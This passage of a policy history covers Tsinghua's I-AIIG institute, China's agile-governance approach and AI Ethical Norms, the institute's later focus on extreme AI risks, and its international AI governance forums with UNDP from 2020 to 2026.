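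If neither side knows enough to write good permanent rules, a regulator can start with guidance or a warning and learn from how companies respond. China handled the face-swapping app ZAO roughly this way in 2019, though the officials may not have had the theory in mind. According to MERICS, users complained within days of the app's release that it infringed their privacy and copyright. Regulators told its parent company to correct the problems. Soon afterwards, the authorities issued a broader rule requiring online services to label audio and video made with deep learning.

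The objection is that people can come to harm while the regulator is still learning. Chinese legal scholars have raised it about a closely related policy, "inclusive and prudent regulation", which gives new kinds of business time to develop and room for trial and error. The policy has been part of Chinese law since January 2020, and Xue combined the two ideas in his 2024 speech, calling for governance that was "predictable, inclusive, prudent, and agile". Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, supports the policy but warns that its flexibility makes regulation uncertain. Liu's remedies include open decision-making, formal trials and stronger supervision of regulators.

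Nanjing's rental market is an example of how lenient regulation can go wrong. *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新* examines the city's support for Danke and other companies that let flats on long leases. Lenient regulation helped the companies grow. When a major external shock came, the regulators had not updated their methods and did not coordinate well enough, and the business model collapsed. Danke had taken rent from tenants in advance while paying landlords in instalments, so tenants faced eviction from flats they had already paid for.

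A supporter of agile governance could reply that Nanjing's regulators were lenient without being agile, since they failed to act as the risk grew. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can be attributed to too little agility. Revising the rules later also does not help the people whom the first version harmed. Somebody whom a faulty health code kept out of a station needed a way to appeal quickly.

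Several years later, the theory still lacked practical detail. *人工智能敏捷治理实践* (2024) describes agility as a consensus in AI governance, but finds little systematic work on how regulators can achieve it. It proposes sorting AI applications by their risks and matching each class to a set of policy tools.

### The Ethical Norms and the institute's part in policy

On 25 September 2021 the national committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*. The Norms turn the broad principles of 2019 into more specific duties for the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Like the principles, they carry no penalties. Under the Norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, stop dealing with an AI system at any time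 and shut it down, so that AI always remains under human control.

Xue chaired the committee, but no source credits the institute with drafting any part of the Norms, and its English list of reports contains no study written for them. He and the other members may well have drawn on their colleagues' work. Yi Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance includes the 2019 principles in its list of documents, *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*. If committee membership were enough to credit an institution with the Norms, Zeng's centre and Megvii would have as good a claim as I-AIIG.

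This fits what MERICS had found three months earlier. Its researchers concluded that central and local governments, companies, academics and the public all had a part in shaping China's approach to AI ethics, which was not entirely top-down. They mentioned the Tsinghua institute in one sentence, on its aim to "actively contribute Chinese wisdom" to global governance. They thought scholars such as Xue and Zeng seemed to be gaining influence, but that it was too early to tell how far they could change policy or company practice.

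MERICS also found that many companies had endorsed ethical principles but few had procedures for applying them. Megvii was an exception because it had an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed foreign members said he had never joined. That spring, I-AIIG had used Megvii and SenseTime as examples of social responsibility. MERICS named both among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

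MERICS wrote for European policymakers and was openly wary of Beijing's aims, but it gave examples of public pressure that worked. A visitor to a wildlife park in Hangzhou sued over its facial recognition gates and won. Several cities restricted the technology or were considering restrictions, and national rules on personal data became stricter. These rules limited companies much more than the state, which kept almost unlimited power to use personal data for public security.

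I-AIIG's 2021 Covid-19 report gives the public little part, except as people whose trust companies need. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen, 2021) recommended relatively ample room for public expression, so that everyone with a stake could join the discussion of AI safety. Gao was one of I-AIIG's academic members by December 2021, so the institute had access to this view.

### The turn to extreme risks

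The institute's current research programme has a different focus. I-AIIG's *Research Focus* lists extreme risk first, covering powerful systems that people might be unable to control and the safety thresholds and "red lines" that scientists could help to define. It also lists the ethics of generative AI, open-source development, international standards and self-driving cars, and still includes agile governance.

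Xue explained the change in his 2024 speech. He recalled that in 2020 some technical experts thought it was too early to discuss governing AI, and "we weren't as concerned" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led many experts to think such systems could arrive much sooner than they had expected. By April 2024, Xue had joined other prominent researchers in submitting a paper to the journal *Science* on the urgent need for global governance.

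The early record supports what he said. As late as December 2021, Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong, told the institute's forum that the challenges of AI included public security, privacy, responsibility, ethics and the digital divide, according to Song and Luan (2021), in *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance*. Andrew Yao, the chair of the institute's academic committee, called for research on algorithms, computing power and privacy protection. Neither is reported to have mentioned loss of control.

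Extreme risks did come up in Chinese AI governance, however. The 2019 principles had called for research into the risks of more advanced AI, Russell and Tegmark had spoken at the June 2020 panel, and the Ethical Norms included the provision on human control. Zeng later founded a separate Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance has published his survey of Chinese opinion on whether people can and should develop "strong AI". At I-AIIG, extreme risks came up before 2022 mainly through guests and Xue's work on the national committee. Neither of the two early reports on the institute's English list is about these risks.

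The institute now works on these risks with organisations that specialise in them. In July 2026 it held a side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as I-AIIG reports. Jia Kai has also turned to these risks. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn against using nuclear arms control as a model for AI. Fu Ying and Chris Meserole both made that comparison in connection with the CISS-Brookings dialogue. Su and Jia argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its technical properties and its effects on security, and that thinking in terms of a new Cold War between China and the United States leaves out everyone else.

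The institute has also continued to study how governments use AI, with firmer methods. According to a recent paper on its website, citizens contact their government less when an AI system answers them, and the effect is stronger with systems that learn than with those that follow fixed rules. I-AIIG did not look for this kind of drawback in 2021. It now also promotes "measurable governance", the use of quantitative indicators to assess whether governance works. By that standard, the Covid-19 report would have needed figures for integration and infrastructure maturity.

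## The Tsinghua forums of December 2020 and December 2021

I-AIIG's largest public event in these years was the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The institute first held it at Tsinghua on 18 and 19 December 2020, and again on 4 and 5 December 2021. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) was the international partner both times. UNDP (2020) called the 2020 forum the first of its kind in China. The aim was a worldwide conversation about governing AI, at a time when governments, companies and NGOs had each published their own principles.

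The clearest account of UNDP's reasons for backing the forum is a speech by its head in China, *Opening Remarks by Ms. Beate Trankmann* (Trankmann, 2020). She argued that the effects of AI would not stop at borders, so the discussion had to be global, like the response to the pandemic. AI could help countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment, but it could also widen the inequalities that UNDP exists to reduce. There were probably practical reasons too, since the forum brought UNDP together with the Chinese ministries that deal with AI and gave the eight-month-old institute a partner known in some 170 countries.

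### The first forum: AI after Covid-19

The 2020 forum's theme was "International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World". TUSDG, Tsinghua's institute for the Sustainable Development Goals, counted more than 70 guests from over 60 institutions, with another 200 or more people following online. Xue also co-directed TUSDG, so its count is not independent of I-AIIG's.

China's ministries of science and technology, foreign affairs, and industry and information technology sent senior civil servants to speak at the opening. Tsinghua University also lists two UN leaders as speakers, Zhao Houlin of the International Telecommunication Union and Fabrizio Hochschild, the secretary-general's special adviser on digital cooperation. Both spoke by video.

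Hochschild was blunter than most guests at such ceremonies. In *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild*, Hochschild (2020) warned, without naming any country, of mass surveillance "for reasons of political suppression, or for commercial exploitation", and of autonomous weapons that would make it hard to trace crimes to a perpetrator. He also pointed out that online retailers' forecasting systems had failed to predict how people would behave in the pandemic, which disrupted supply.

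He also spoke at length about inequality between countries. Some 3.6 billion people had no internet connection, and rich countries were adopting AI much faster than poor ones. Many international initiatives on AI had no members from developing countries. Common rules for sharing data could exclude these countries again, because their records are often incomplete. Hochschild wanted the UN to bring everyone together, and recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI with members from inside and outside government.

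Near the end he supported a kind of Hippocratic oath for AI researchers, an idea he credited to Max Tegmark, and suggested that scientists stigmatise harmful AI as they had some nuclear and biochemical research. This is harder with AI because software that finds a lost child in a crowd can also find a dissident. Scientists would have to condemn particular uses, which they often cannot control.

Trankmann discussed similar issues in milder terms. She said that algorithms can inherit the biases of the people who program them and that the growth of data creates opportunities for abuse. She listed contact tracing among the useful applications of AI in the pandemic and privacy among the risks, but did not connect the two or mention China's health code.

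The programme in I-AIIG's *Agenda* was broader than the opening. The session on Covid-19 included executives from SenseTime and Megvii, whose products the institute praised in its report three months later. It also included Effy Vayena, who co-chaired a World Health Organization expert group on the ethics of AI in health. CISS ran the session on AI and international security. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence organised one on safety, with speakers including Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who argues that people may be unable to control advanced AI.

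UNDP organised two sessions, one on sustainable development and one on international cooperation. Thomas Davin of UNICEF said that about half the world was offline, so training data came largely from rich countries and "we are teaching machines the problems and assumptions of the rich world". Yi Zeng reported that only 0.1 per cent of more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science had a real connection to the Sustainable Development Goals. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation argued that without rules made for AI, older laws would govern it, and those could stifle the young technology just as people worried new regulation would.

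The institute turned the discussions into a white paper in Chinese and English. I-AIIG's *Outcome Report* (2021) is dated 12 March 2021, but I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024) places the release during that year's G20 summit, held in Rome at the end of October. The institute may have finished the paper in the spring and presented it again in the autumn. The second forum took place only weeks after the summit, yet neither I-AIIG nor UNDP mentioned the paper in their reports on the forum, so it does not seem to have set the agenda for what followed.

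### The second forum: what "balanced" and "inclusive" meant

The theme in 2021 was "To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System". Speakers used "balanced" and "inclusive" to mean different things, which made both easier to accept, and there is no record of anyone at the forum opposing either.

The Chinese officials mainly spoke of a balance between developing AI and keeping it safe. Li Meng, the vice minister of science and technology, said that governance should be agile to strike that balance, "adaptive and inclusive" so that different groups share the benefits, and sustainable so that development is green as well as intelligent. The words "adaptive and inclusive" also appear in the English version of the national committee's eighth principle. I-AIIG's introduction to the forum described a slightly different balance, between the needs of industry and the duty to protect people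 and the planet.

Speakers meant at least three things by inclusion. Li focused on who benefits. Trankmann wanted the conversation to be open to representatives of all countries. Xu Haoliang, a UN assistant secretary-general at UNDP, was concerned with bias and with bringing companies and the public into governance alongside states. He said AI is "only as good as the humans that deploy it", the data behind it and the standards that govern it.

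Wang Yongqing, a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's top advisory body, called for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory digital development environment". Chinese officials often use such language to object that foreign restrictions on Chinese technology companies exclude China.

These meanings can conflict. A government can support a seat for every country and still give its citizens no say in how it uses AI. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, who was running the UN technology envoy's office, came closest to raising this when she called for AI that was "human rights based", according to UNDP's *Tsinghua AI Forum* (2021). I-AIIG left those words out of its summary of her speech, but included her call for global cooperation and her reference to *Our Common Agenda*, a report in which Guterres had suggested that AI might need more global regulation.

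Officials from the other two ministries spoke about China's part in making the rules. Xu Xiaolan, the vice minister of industry and information technology, offered to work with others on inclusive norms and to contribute "more Chinese wisdom" to international institutions for AI. Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China had issued ethical norms for researchers and clarified how it would supervise them. He called for AI to comply with international law, for closer evaluation of the technology, and for future measures to regulate its military uses. Nine days later, China presented its position paper on military AI at the UN.

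Andrew Yao, chair of the academic committee, spoke by video. He treated governance partly as a research problem and expected a balanced and inclusive system to make AI more useful and more secure.

### Who came, and what they agreed

The figures for the second forum come from I-AIIG itself. In its 2024 summary, it claims more than 70 experts, over 500 participants online and in person, 160 news reports and 3 million livestream views. The figure of 500 was first an estimate in a report the institute wrote as the forum opened, and no final count seems to have replaced it. The number of views can count the same person more than once. The December 2021 report names 14 countries, while the 2024 summary gives 20. Song and Luan name the same 14 in China Daily but add "and other countries", so the shorter list may be incomplete.

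The clearest change from 2020 was that the Chinese officials were more senior. The ministries of science and industry sent department-level officials to the first forum and vice ministers to the second. The advisory body's speaker in 2020, Wang Qinmin, was a former vice-chairman, while its 2021 speaker, Wang Yongqing, was still in office. UNDP also sent a more senior figure, but the head of the UN telecommunications agency did not return for the opening.

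The programme grew from five thematic sessions to seven. Covid-19 no longer had its own session, and Tsinghua University announced new ones on climate, algorithmic bias, the AI gap between countries, and trust between cultures, plus a discussion of the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. Five student teams presented ideas for using AI to meet the UN's goals. The climate panel also discussed the energy that data centres consume. The forum's introduction, which described hopes that AI would lead to a "greener future", had not mentioned this.

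Neither forum produced a vote, a declaration or a commitment by any government. UNDP reported a consensus in one 2020 session that some form of AI governance was necessary and inevitable, and that companies should have a part in it. A year later it reported agreement on something more specific, a global platform for governments and other parties. Panellists discussing the gap between countries singled out the UN to lead it. Xue had moved in the same direction. In 2020 he said that cooperation could draw on existing international mechanisms, and in 2021 he applauded the idea of building a mechanism within the UN system.

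That conclusion suited both partners. UNDP is part of the UN, where China has a seat. China did not belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, both of which were already working on the subject. Guterres had proposed a UN body before the first forum met, so the agreement is better evidence of support for his proposal than of a new idea.

### A meeting place or a platform for China

The forums brought foreign and Chinese experts together on a larger scale than the CISS-Brookings talks. The 2020 speakers included researchers, officials and business people from Sri Lanka, India, Malaysia and South Africa as well as Europe and the United States. Some disagreed with the idea of a single set of rules. Yeong Zee Kin, a Singaporean regulator, wanted countries to accept that principles would vary between regions and cultures, and to adjust their existing laws.

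Outside organisations also shaped parts of the programme. On the first day of the 2021 forum, Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers, Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and a Tsinghua centre held a workshop on cross-cultural cooperation. This was probably the forum's session on trust, since all three were forum partners. *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance, 2022) lists distrust and a lack of interest in other cultures' values among the obstacles to be discussed. Such a session suggests that the forum was more than a showcase for government policy.

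The opening ceremonies were much closer to an official platform. Each had eight speakers apart from the host, four of them current or former Chinese officials. No one spoke for a foreign government at either opening, so China was the only state that could set out its policy there. Song and Luan began their China Daily report with Wang Yongqing's account of that policy. The institute's stated mission of supporting China's role in AI governance also suggests that the openings had an official purpose.

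The openings therefore fit the view of the forums as a platform, and the later sessions fit the view of them as a meeting place, but the two parts were weakly connected. The 2020 agenda sets aside time for questions after one group of talks, including one by a foreign ministry official, but none after the ministries' opening speeches. Hochschild could warn about political surveillance, and Chinese officials could describe their approach to AI as responsible, without either having to answer the other.

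### What grew from the UN ties

The forum became an annual event and gradually moved away from Beijing. The 2022 forum was online, and I-AIIG lists UNESCO, UN Women and the International Labour Organization as supporters alongside UNDP. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology co-hosted the 2023 forum, where Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, chaired a session on the most capable AI models with speakers from the American companies Anthropic and xAI. The forum was then held in Singapore, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens* (2024), and in Melbourne, according to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025*.

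The forum returned to Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, with sessions on law, education and children's well-being, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). Harry Shum, whom Tsinghua had listed among the experts for the 2021 forum, spoke as chairman of the host university's council. Xie (2026), in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, reports his view that broad principles must become clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. Sharing the forum with universities elsewhere has made it less of a Tsinghua event. Hong Kong's justice secretary used the occasion to promote the city as a base for global talks on AI.

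The UN connection also became permanent with a United Nations University hub, which opened at the institute in April 2026. Yang Bin, who had hosted both early opening ceremonies, signed the agreement for it. Liang Zheng coordinates the hub with a researcher from the UN university's institute in Macau. *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* describes plans that include joint research on monitoring AI risks, a dual master's degree, and internships that prepare students for careers in international organisations.

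In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a platform much like the one the 2021 speakers had wanted. Nearly 200 people attended the institute's side event there, held with the Simon Institute, according to I-AIIG (2026). The speakers included Stuart Russell, a Kenyan technology envoy, a Chinese ambassador and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xue objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality, and proposed "safe zones" in which scientists from rival countries could keep working together on subjects such as AI safety.
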